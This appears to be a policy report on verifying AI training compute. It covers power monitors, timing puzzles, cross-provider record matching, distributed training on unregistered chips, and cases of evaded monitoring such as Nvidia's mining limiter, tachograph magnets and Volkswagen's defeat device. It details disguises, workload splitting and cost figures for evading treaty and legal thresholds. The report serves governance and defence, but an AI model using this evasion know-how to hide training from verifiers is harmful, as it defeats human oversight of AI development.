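An alarm from this monitor means the work was undeclared, but the work may not have been training. Non-AI programs set it off almost continuously, as did a training run that discarded every update and therefore produced no trained model.

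### One meter for a whole facility

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on a facility's power supply, which would avoid the work of putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips. When many chips train a model together, they typically all compute at the same time and then all exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering requests from the public doesn't produce this shared rhythm, because the requests start and finish at different times.

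The program follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. Its most successful form hid 73% of the five-minute windows, although a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of the runs. With this form, the chips processed as many tokens as before, but the model learned less from each one. In a test with 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same prediction error. Another form required 267% more. Measuring throughput, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, would have shown no penalty for these disguises.

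Kimpson and colleagues had no data from a real facility for this experiment, so they constructed the power pattern of inference themselves. An operator could install batteries that smooth out the rhythm, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of texts offline, may have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms.

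A facility meter also measures total energy, which might limit how much computation an operator can hide, even if the verifier can't tell what kind it is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that this limit is weak. On an A100, the energy needed for one operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the difference came from the number format, since calculations with fewer digits need less energy, but the values of the numbers alone changed the energy by a factor of almost two. An operator can therefore do its declared work with numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

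In one demonstration, the declared work used about a fifth of the chip's capacity and hidden work used another 41%, but the total energy was still consistent with honest work. In the worst case, a verifier could not use the energy total to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A verifier that could also repeat the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed would get a much tighter limit. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, which Kimpson and colleagues trusted as a laboratory instrument. A real facility meter would add its own uncertainty.

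### Timing the answers to puzzles

Probes and meters require somebody to install equipment on site and guard it. Monfared and colleagues tried to find out whether a chip is busy by sending it puzzles over a network. The verifier can check each answer easily, and it measures how long the chip takes. Other work on the same chip competes for its resources and delays the answer. They designed four kinds of puzzle, which put pressure on different parts of the chip:

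- **Hash search.** The chip tries random inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a given number. This occupies its general arithmetic units and memory.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The chip has to multiply large matrices, which occupies the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- **Sequential calculation.** The chip squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so adding processors doesn't make the chain any faster.
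- **Memory access.** The verifier places a large block of random data in the chip's fast memory and later asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room, the chip has to fetch the data over a slower connection.

Monfared and colleagues consider four settings. In the hardest, the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer and can use only the answers and their timing. In the second, it trusts the host, and in the third, a protected area of the host. The trusted part can send the puzzles and log the responses. In the fourth, the host and chip both use the manufacturer's confidential-computing mode, which keeps the workload secret but doesn't show how the workload uses the chip.

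On a T4, a small data-center GPU, a hash search took longer when a language model with 1.1 billion parameters was running, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. On an H100, larger language models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle. For the memory puzzle, the verifier placed a 60-gigabyte block of data on the H100. Moving the block to the host's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice even over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model was large enough to push part of the block out, which made the delay visible.

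Hash searches need many repetitions because their solution times vary widely by chance. The times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average. A verifier would need about 330 answers to detect a 20% slowdown with a 5% risk of error in either direction. The sequential puzzle's times vary much less, and a single answer to the memory puzzle can be enough.

The first three puzzles have to run continuously. In ten-minute tests, they increased power consumption, took up memory and slowed the language model running alongside them. The memory puzzle ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and had a negligible effect on power and speed. But its data must stay in memory between challenges and takes up 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory of a typical H100. An operator is unlikely to accept that on a chip serving a large model, although the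 same idea may be useful for filling memory the operator has declared empty.

All four puzzles detect contention, meaning that something else is using the chip, but they don't identify the type of work. The competing programs in these tests were language models doing inference, but training or a weather simulation could cause the same delay. A slow answer is suspicious if the chip should be idle, but the verifier would expect one if the chip should be serving customers.

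A fast answer shows that the responding chip had spare capacity, but it may not be the chip the verifier meant to test. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, which can identify the GPU model but not the individual GPU. They accept that another GPU of the same model might answer. That may be reasonable for checking whether a customer gets the promised hardware, but a verifier looking for hidden training could be testing a spare chip while the declared one trains. They also don't report rates of false alarms or missed detections, which would depend on thresholds set for each type of hardware.

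### Trust, access and cost

The table converts the throughput penalties into extra chip time so they are easier to compare with the learning costs in the facility simulation.

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Access needed | Burden on an honest operator | Extra chip time or computation for disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe | Its own probe and suitable example recordings | Guarded equipment at each chip | Inspectors on site, no slowdown | 39–226% |
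| Facility meter (simulated) | Its own meter and knowledge of the site's normal power use | One sealed meter per supply | Little, no slowdown | 93–267% |
| Continuous puzzles | Its own clock and the difficulty of the puzzles | Network connection | Slower service, more power and memory | Not measured |
| Memory puzzle | Its own clock and the slower access to outside memory | Network connection | Large block of reserved memory | Not measured |

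The percentages for the probe include disguises that the classifier nearly always caught, while those for the facility meter cover only the disguise that worked, so they can't be used to rank the two instruments. They do suggest that physical disguise can be burdensome enough to deter some operators.

Probes also create a confidentiality problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. An operator might therefore object to a probe that takes 10 million samples a second. The classifier worked almost as well with 38,000 samples a second, so the two sides could agree on a slower probe. Somebody would still have to test how much the slower probe reveals.

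A verifier could use a probe together with signed counters, and an operator would then need a disguise that works against both. None of these experiments tested that combination. The benefit may be smaller than the separate detection rates suggest, because both classifiers had trouble with diluted LoRA, and a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

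## Studies of splitting a workload across devices and providers

An operator that can't disguise a training run on one group of chips may be able to divide it among several groups. This causes two problems that papers on AI governance often treat as one. If every chip keeps a log, each part of the run leaves an accurate but harmless-looking record, and the verifier must work out which records belong together. If the operator moves the work to chips that keep no log, the verifier has no records to match and must first find the chips.

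### Joining records from several providers

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could solve the problem of joining records mostly with measurements they already make. They expect compute structuring to take three forms:

- **Sequential workloads.** The operator trains a model at one provider for a while, then carries the partly trained weights to the next. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest form, because the training itself hardly changes.
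- **Disaggregated workloads.** Several providers or accounts train copies of the same model at the same time on different data, and the copies regularly share their updates.
- **Masked workloads.** The operator makes training look like inference or like non-AI work such as weather simulation.

Their method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
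2. Providers can measure each job's hardware, duration, operations, memory use and network traffic without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers rather than names.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

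The reporting in the fourth assumption joins the records, and providers do little of it so far. Heim and colleagues point out that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that exchanging them may conflict with competition law. The exchange also fails if an operator rents chips under several names, so providers need to know who ultimately controls each customer. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judged that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly.

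In the proposed method, each provider first classifies its own jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider classifies it as training. Otherwise, the provider checks the job against three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of communication between servers. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a total-operations threshold of 10²⁴, since a hundred jobs of that size could add up to one run at the limit. They would set the operations-per-second threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For 10²⁶ operations over three years, that threshold is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top speed of roughly a thousand H100s.

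The verifier then looks at each customer's suspicious jobs across all providers. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. If a sum reaches the legal limit, or the combined rate is too high, an inspector investigates the customer.

Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through cases and report no experiments. Sequential splitting fails because the stages add up to the same total as an uninterrupted run. Masking fails, they argue, because an operator can add activity to a job but can't reduce the numbers compared with the thresholds. This is true of total operations but not of communication, which newer training methods reduce drastically. However, a job stays on the list as long as it reaches any one of the thresholds.

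The list will include almost every large customer, because serving a popular chatbot can be enough to reach all three thresholds. The verifier would also add up a customer's successive jobs even if they were unrelated. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because few companies run jobs of this size. But inspectors would then have to find out whether a customer was training, and for the leading AI companies they would have to do so constantly.

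Providers could shorten the list with a workload classifier, but one provider's mistake could then hide the whole run. In the earlier example of a 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run split across three providers, if one provider labels its part as inference, the other two report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the joined record is below the European threshold. If each provider recognised its part 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the operator could use the same disguise everywhere. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against structuring "collapses" if customers can hide training from their own provider. Their classifier has caught such disguises only on machines with up to eight chips, whereas each part of this run would occupy over a thousand chips for three months.

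### Runs whose parts barely communicate

Copies of a model that train at different providers have to share updates, and Seferis and Fist use this traffic to tell which simultaneous jobs belong together. After every training step, each copy normally sends about as much data as the model contains. Training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Low-communication methods avoid the problem by letting each copy train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of its changes.

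Seferis and Fist knew of these methods, but the evidence they cite covers only models with up to a billion parameters, trained on four servers. They expected a frontier run's traffic to remain conspicuous even after a thousandfold reduction, partly because it would come at regular intervals. Covenant AI has since coordinated the training of a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. According to Clark (2026, *ImportAI 449*), about 20 participants each contributed eight B200 chips, and the model resembles a good one from 2023 or 2024.

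Whether such traffic stands out depends on the threshold. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of the model by the number of updates and then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. Take a model with 160 billion parameters, which occupies about 320 gigabytes, and 100,000 updates:

Full traffic: 320 GB × 100,000 = 32,000 TB

Threshold at a thousandth of this: 32 TB

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes methods for a model of this size that would cut the traffic by a factor of almost 3,000, to about 11 terabytes. The verifier would miss the connection unless it lowered the threshold to perhaps a ten-thousandth. But it would then also connect unrelated jobs, because an honest company would send just as much traffic by copying its finished model to 35 data centers.

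The timing of the traffic may not help much either. Kryś and colleagues report that participants in INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that an operator could lengthen the interval to obscure the pattern. Honest companies also train across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues expect limits on electricity supply to make this more common.

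Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run exchange almost nothing. Researchers have trained components of a model, called experts, separately and combined them at the end, though only at a small scale. Reinforcement learning allows a run to be divided in another way, which the three categories leave out. One provider's chips could generate text with a fixed model while another provider's chips train on that text. Only the text would have to pass between them, and a trillion tokens take up roughly four terabytes. The first provider's records would correctly show only inference.

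### Whether splitting still takes more than ten providers

Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its computation below a limit at each one. They assumed that the limit is slightly above the computation used for the largest existing models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much. A run ten times the limit must be split into more than ten parts for each part to stay below it. They doubted that a developer could find so many providers with enough chips, let alone use them all without attracting attention.

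The arithmetic still holds for a run of that size, but a run only 20% over the limit needs two providers. Developers also need less computation for the same result as their methods improve, and Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the amount falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in 2026, so two providers could split the run and each stay under a limit of 10²⁶. Soon afterwards, one provider could do the whole run under the limit.

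The limit also determines how many providers could host a part. At a realistic speed, a part just under 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and few companies can rent out that many. A part just under 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,200. The estimate is therefore more reassuring for California's threshold of 10²⁶ than for the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Heim and colleagues also recommend that providers record the rate of computation, not just the total. A developer that changes provider every month might never reach the limit at any of them, but it still has to rent enough chips at each to reach the limit eventually. A provider would see this from the rate even if it knew nothing about the others.

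### Why more monitored chips do not help

If all the chips save snapshots of their weights, as Shavit proposes, the verifier has less work joining records, because the training transcript behind a single snapshot has to account for the whole run, including the parts on other chips or at other providers. Shavit also proves that an operator can't lower the chance of detection by using many chips so briefly that most of them never save a snapshot.

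As in Shavit's inspection formula, a is one chip's FLOP per day, C the operator's stock of chips and f the average number of snapshots per chip per day. For a run of H FLOP that takes t days, the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part and holds a snapshot is:

q(t) = (H / aCt) × (1 − e^(−ft))

If the operator shortens t, the first factor grows by more than the second shrinks. The run takes the same number of chip-days however the operator divides it, so it leaves the same number of snapshots on average. One snapshot is enough to incriminate a chip, so many of the snapshots are redundant when the run uses a small group of chips. In a larger group, fewer are redundant, so more chips have a snapshot that can expose the run.

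In the earlier example, 3,819 of an operator's 100,000 chips completed the run in 30 days, and 62 inspections had a 90% chance of exposing it. Suppose the operator instead uses three times as many chips for ten days. Each chip is less likely to hold a snapshot (63% instead of 95%), but about 7,200 chips hold one, up from 3,600. The same 62 inspections would have a 99% chance of exposing the run.

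Shavit calculates that an operator who uses fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long. The reduction is small because the verifier gets more rounds of inspections.

The theorem assumes that every chip in the run saves snapshots at the same random rate, that the verifier inspects chips after the run has ended, and that splitting leaves the total computation unchanged. In practice, splitting usually wastes some computation, which would produce extra snapshots and help the verifier.

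Ensuring that the verifier has a complete list of chips to choose from is harder. If ten operators with 100,000 chips each share the run, only about 0.4% of each operator's chips take part. Inspecting 62 chips at one operator would expose the run 20% of the time, and the verifier would need to inspect 62 chips at each of the ten to restore the 90% chance of detection. Shavit suggests treating all operators as one, but expects this to be practical only for the largest runs. The theorem also doesn't cover chips that are exempt from monitoring or that the operator never declared.

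### Training on chips that keep no log

Rahman models a developer that trains entirely on undeclared chips under a treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer keeps every site below the registration threshold, connects the sites over 100-megabit-per-second internet lines, and trains for up to two years.

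Training this way is inefficient, and the model first discounts the computation for the effects of distributing it:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the number of operations that the chips perform. C_local is the number that a single data center would need to make the same progress. The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors:

- Copies of the model drift apart between updates, which costs about 2–10% of the computation.
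- Compressing the updates makes them slightly inaccurate and costs about 1%.
- Copies that learn from different data may improve in different directions, so their average can be worse than the individual copies. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and causes most of the loss in the majority of runs.
- If a copy is too large for one site, several sites have to pass compressed intermediate results to each other, which causes a further loss.

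The model then adjusts for quality. For any amount of computation, there is a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla-optimal. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train too small a model on too much data. Rahman expresses this loss as a factor χ:

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_quality is the computation that would produce an equally good model in one data center with the best balance. The table shows four of the cheapest configurations Rahman found for reaching a given C_local. The costs cover only hardware.

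| Target for C_local (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Sites | η | χ | C_quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $30.7 million | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $441 million | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The smallest run overshoots its target. In the largest run, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 12 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that a well-planned run in one data center would need for the same result.

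Rahman concludes that developers could evade the treaty for under $2 million, the EU AI Act for $31 million and California's SB 53 for $3.8 billion. The quality adjustment makes evasion of SB 53 much less worrying, because the $3.8 billion of hidden hardware would produce a model that the developer could have trained openly with about a fifth of the law's computation threshold. The developer would also be spending this money to avoid penalties of up to $1 million.

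The $31 million run has the same problem, since an equally good model would need less than 10²⁵ FLOP in a data center. The cheapest run in the table with a C_quality above the European threshold costs $441 million, but cheaper ones may exist, because Rahman minimised the cost of C_local. He also considers the adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, which developers often prefer because smaller models are cheaper to run. This may apply to the $31 million run, whose model is overtrained by a factor of 7, but hardly to the largest run, whose model is overtrained by a factor of 51. Evading the treaty makes the most sense, because two small sites are enough to produce a model that nobody could legally train in a data center.

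The smallest run is closest to what developers have actually done. Training the Covenant model took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the treaty's limit, at sites slightly more powerful than those the treaty would leave unregistered. The run also performed better than Rahman had expected. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the participants compressed updates by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality, whereas he had originally assumed a factor of 16 in his model.

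The cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is an extrapolation, because the run would be about 200 times larger than Covenant's. Rahman derived the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. C_quality for a run on 2,000 sites falls by about half under more cautious assumptions about passing compressed results between sites. The largest run would also need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. Rahman is confident that distributed runs can cross the thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures for the largest ones.

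### Finding the hidden chips

Slow connections would be a serious obstacle. In Rahman's model, cutting the bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a government would have to limit bandwidth for nearly everyone, since a developer with expensive hardware at each site can easily pay for a faster connection.

Rahman doesn't expect much from monitoring internet traffic either. Each site sends less data than an average American household connection can carry, and encryption hides the content. *The Closing Window* (2026) still lists such monitoring as an option for internet providers, but says competent operators might get around it.

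Rahman first recommends closing a gap in the treaty. The treaty defines clusters by speed alone, so an owner can leave a site unregistered even if it has far more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). If the treaty also covered every site with more memory than that, the largest model that fits on an unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would need roughly five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and a 10²⁵ run would cost about 50% more.

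An extra $15 million would not deter a large company, but the extra sites might, because each one needs premises, deliveries and maintenance that somebody could notice. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if the memory limit proves insufficient, though this would require more intrusive checks.

Chip tracking is especially effective against distributed training, which needs more chips than a run in one data center. Owners would report every purchase, transfer and disposal to a registry. Servers at known locations could also verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. If a large group of chips stopped replying, the authorities would have reason to investigate. However, most chips already in use can't be upgraded to support these location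 checks and will remain useful for years.

Rahman also mentions hardware that would allow fast connections only within approved groups of chips. This seems less promising, because the training methods in his model were designed for slow connections.

He rates whistleblower rewards as highly effective against companies, because installing and maintaining hundreds of sites takes many people. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can already receive 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would reward reports of illegal chip exports. Rewards are less effective against governments, because a foreign programme can't easily reach their employees.

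Financial investigators could look for large undeclared purchases of chips, and inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice. Finding one site might expose the others. But newer methods allow training to continue after some sites are lost, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections. He accepts that no single measure would stop a determined government.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a sceptic, Mueller, who regards AI computation as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman's cost figures support these doubts much more for small runs than for large ones, since thousands of sites and billions of dollars of chips are hard to hide, even if no single building looks suspicious. Kryś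 and colleagues expect companies with the most chips to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt the same improvements in training.

An operator could also combine logged and unlogged chips, since a single run can use different types. It might do most of the training on registered chips, keep that part below the limit, and do the rest on older hardware that nobody tracks. The logs would be correct, and comparing them across providers would not reveal the missing part. Weight snapshots might reveal it, because the updates from the unlogged chips would change the weights on the registered ones. If the operator left those updates out of its training transcript, a verifier that repeated the declared steps would arrive at different weights.

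## Deployed systems whose genuine records or checks were misled

No regulator yet relies on signed usage records from AI chips, so the evidence comes from theory, laboratory tests and models. But regulators and companies have long used other devices to record or recognise what people do, and some of those people had good reason to mislead the devices. Four examples are Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, the tachographs in European lorries, Volkswagen's diesel cars, and a Nikon camera that signs its pictures. The mining limit comes closest to monitoring AI, because it required a GPU to recognise an unwanted workload that the GPU's owner wanted to run.

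### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people were buying up gaming graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A card mined by trying inputs until it found one with a suitable hash, much as in the hash puzzles that Monfared and colleagues tested. The more hashes it tried per second (its hash rate), the more its owner earned.

In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced a limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060, a graphics card that went on sale on 25 February 2021. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia launched separate cards for miners at the same time, so it also had a commercial interest in keeping miners and gamers apart. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate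 drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, a spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

Less than three weeks later, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lacked part of the limiter's code (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Its signature was genuine, so the card accepted the driver and mined at full speed. The check could not catch Nvidia's mistake because a signature confirms only who issued the software. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

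In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards and gave them firmware that refused older drivers. Cards already sold kept their full speed. According to Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021), Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it depended on memory speed and consisted almost entirely of random memory reads. Smith had not seen the limiter slow down other work. Miners could also change little about the job, since the Ethereum network accepted only results from the prescribed algorithm. An AI developer, by contrast, can change the batch size, the number format or even the training method and still end up with a useful model.

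Miners nevertheless recovered the lost speed in stages. By about August 2021, some mining programs had reached 70% of the full hash rate, according to KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. Another program used the remaining 30% to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that completely removed the limit on most affected cards, as The Block reported in *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested it on one card in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, and the hash rate rose from 77 million to about 109 million hashes per second. The software did not yet remove the limit on two cards with a newer version of the limiter. Twelve days later, NiceHash announced that it could recover 90% of their speed, according to TechPowerUp's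 *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that Nvidia did not mention this in the release notes. PC Gamer confirmed the change by mining a currency similar to Ethereum with the old and new drivers, and the hash rate rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

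NiceHash did not explain its method, so the case does not show that GPUs failed to recognise the mining algorithm, which is simple and published, let alone that they would fail to recognise AI training. NiceHash may have made mining look like other work, which would be a failure of recognition, or it may have disabled the limiter, which would be closer to tampering. Only a failure of recognition would bear directly on workload classifiers.

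The miners also got faster feedback than an AI operator might. The limiter reacted at once, so a programmer could try a change and check the hash rate to see whether it had worked. If a chip only logs its activity, the operator might learn that its disguise had failed only when the verifier accused it, unless it had its own copy of the classifier to practise on. Miners also risked nothing by trying, whereas an AI company might face a fine. Nvidia had to avoid false alarms because each one would have slowed down a paying customer's game, but a verifier can respond to a doubtful alarm by asking the operator about it.

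Mining the second currency is a better parallel with AI. Miners accepted the limit on Ethereum and used the idle capacity to mine the other currency, so they lost much less than Nvidia intended. An AI company that hid training among its customers' inference would be in a similar position.

Nvidia could not say how well the limiter worked. Nearly all the desktop gaming cards of that generation had it by early 2022, but the company told investors in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, which Docoh reproduces, that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. Sales of its special mining cards had fallen from $105 million to $24 million in one quarter. The drop doesn't suggest that the limiter led many miners to buy those cards instead, though sales could have fallen for other reasons.

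### Lorries that appeared to stand still

EU law limits how long lorry drivers may drive before they must rest. Since 1 May 2006, new lorries have had digital tachographs to record driving time. A sensor on the gearbox detects motion and sends the data to a unit in the cab, which stores and signs the record.

Some drivers placed a magnet on the tachograph's sensor to stop it from registering motion. In 2009, an English court fined a driver £200 after his tachograph had shown him at rest while he was driving, according to the British trade magazine Commercial Motor. The unit in the cab had worked correctly. It recorded the data it received with the right time and identity, and the signature was valid, but the data from the sensor was wrong and no later step could correct it.

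The European Commission's research centre examined such attacks, and the Commission then changed the technical rules. Regulation 1266/2009 calls for better protection of the link to the sensor and for "additional and independent, internal and external sources" to corroborate the motion data. If the gearbox sensor indicates a standstill while another source shows the lorry covering 80 kilometres, the contradiction gives an inspector a reason to examine the vehicle.

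Later "smart" tachographs connect to satellite positioning. They can also transmit data to an officer at the roadside, according to the regulation's preamble on EU Monitor. Replacing the old devices was slow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) let lorries in domestic transport keep the first generation until the end of its life, and gave those in international transport 15 years to change, a deadline the EU later brought forward. A verifier that wanted better meters on AI chips would face the same delay with the chips already in use.

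An external instrument on a GPU's power supply corresponds to the satellite receiver, and can expose a false reading from the chip's own sensor. A tachograph recognises driving automatically, but when the lorry is standing still, even a perfect one relies on the driver to select whether he is resting or doing other work, such as unloading. Satellite data can confirm that the lorry stood in a depot for 45 minutes, but not whether the driver slept or moved crates, which the law treats differently. An inspector who doubts the driver's entry has to look at delivery notes or ask the depot. A second meter on a GPU likewise can't show what the power was used for.

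### Cars that recognised the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but regulators wrongly assumed that the cars behaved the same way on the road.

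The software could recognize an emissions test because the test followed a fixed procedure. *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, in Scientific American, quotes the EPA's notice to Volkswagen, which lists steering position, speed and air pressure among the inputs the software used to detect the test.

Routine checks on cars already in use did not indicate a problem, according to a Congressional Research Service report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Manufacturers ran one programme of these checks themselves, and the agency tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Testing more cars would have made no difference, because inspections cannot find non-compliant cars if every one of them passes the test. Shavit's random inspections work only because a non-compliant chip will probably hold a snapshot that exposes it.

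The discovery came from outside the agency. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three European diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on the road. In 2014, the researchers found raised emissions both in older Volkswagens and in newer ones with a different exhaust-treatment system, as DieselNet reports in *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The same fault was unlikely to occur in both systems by chance.

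The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. The EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done, according to CARB's release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September. A week later, it told all manufacturers that it would add tests to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

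A log that covers every hour of a chip's life is less exposed to this trick than a laboratory check, because there is no separate test to recognise. But an operator that knows when inspectors will make a spot check can run its declared work that day. Kimpson's monitor is especially vulnerable because it depends on its first recordings. Random timing, as in Shavit's memory snapshots, defends against such preparation but not against a disguise that runs all day.

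On-road testing worked so well because researchers could measure the nitrogen oxides that the law limited. An inspector who suspects a tachograph can likewise check whether the lorry moved. No instrument can measure the computation that counts as training under the AI Act.

### A camera that signed the wrong picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera with a service meant to increase "the credibility of images". The service follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a camera with a digital certificate installed attaches a hard-to-alter record of the device, date, time and photographer to each picture. An editor can check this record before publishing the picture.

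Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault. *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, from heise online, reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had shown how to get around the authenticity check with the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several pictures into one. He could make the camera sign an image whose content came from somewhere else, without a stolen key. The record could give the correct device and time, but an editor would wrongly conclude that the camera had photographed the scene.

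Nikon suspended the service and told users in an email that it would revoke the certificates it had issued (reproduced in Nikon Rumors, *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, 2025). Without revocation, images signed by exploiting the fault would still have passed the check after a repair. But revocation also meant that honest photographers could no longer use their signed pictures as proof of origin, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

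heise online found that cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's online service still signed images. Tools for checking images also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argues that the makers of those tools have to change them too.

Like the tachograph, the camera correctly processed a false input, but nobody needed to tamper with a sensor. The user only had to combine two legitimate functions in a way the designers had not foreseen. AI chips have far more functions than a camera, and their owners write their own programs. The nearest equivalent for an AI chip is a log containing the hash of an approved program that ran on data the verifier never approved.

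If somebody found a comparable weakness in the firmware that signs usage records, every record from that version would become doubtful, perhaps years of them. Even honest operators could no longer use those records to show compliance. An operator that had kept its training transcripts could still offer them for checking, but without them it would have only the doubtful log.

### Failures that nobody has found

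All four cases are known because somebody exposed them, and in each case that was fairly easy for an outsider to do.

| Case | Type of failure | Who exposed it | Why they could |
|---|---|---|---|
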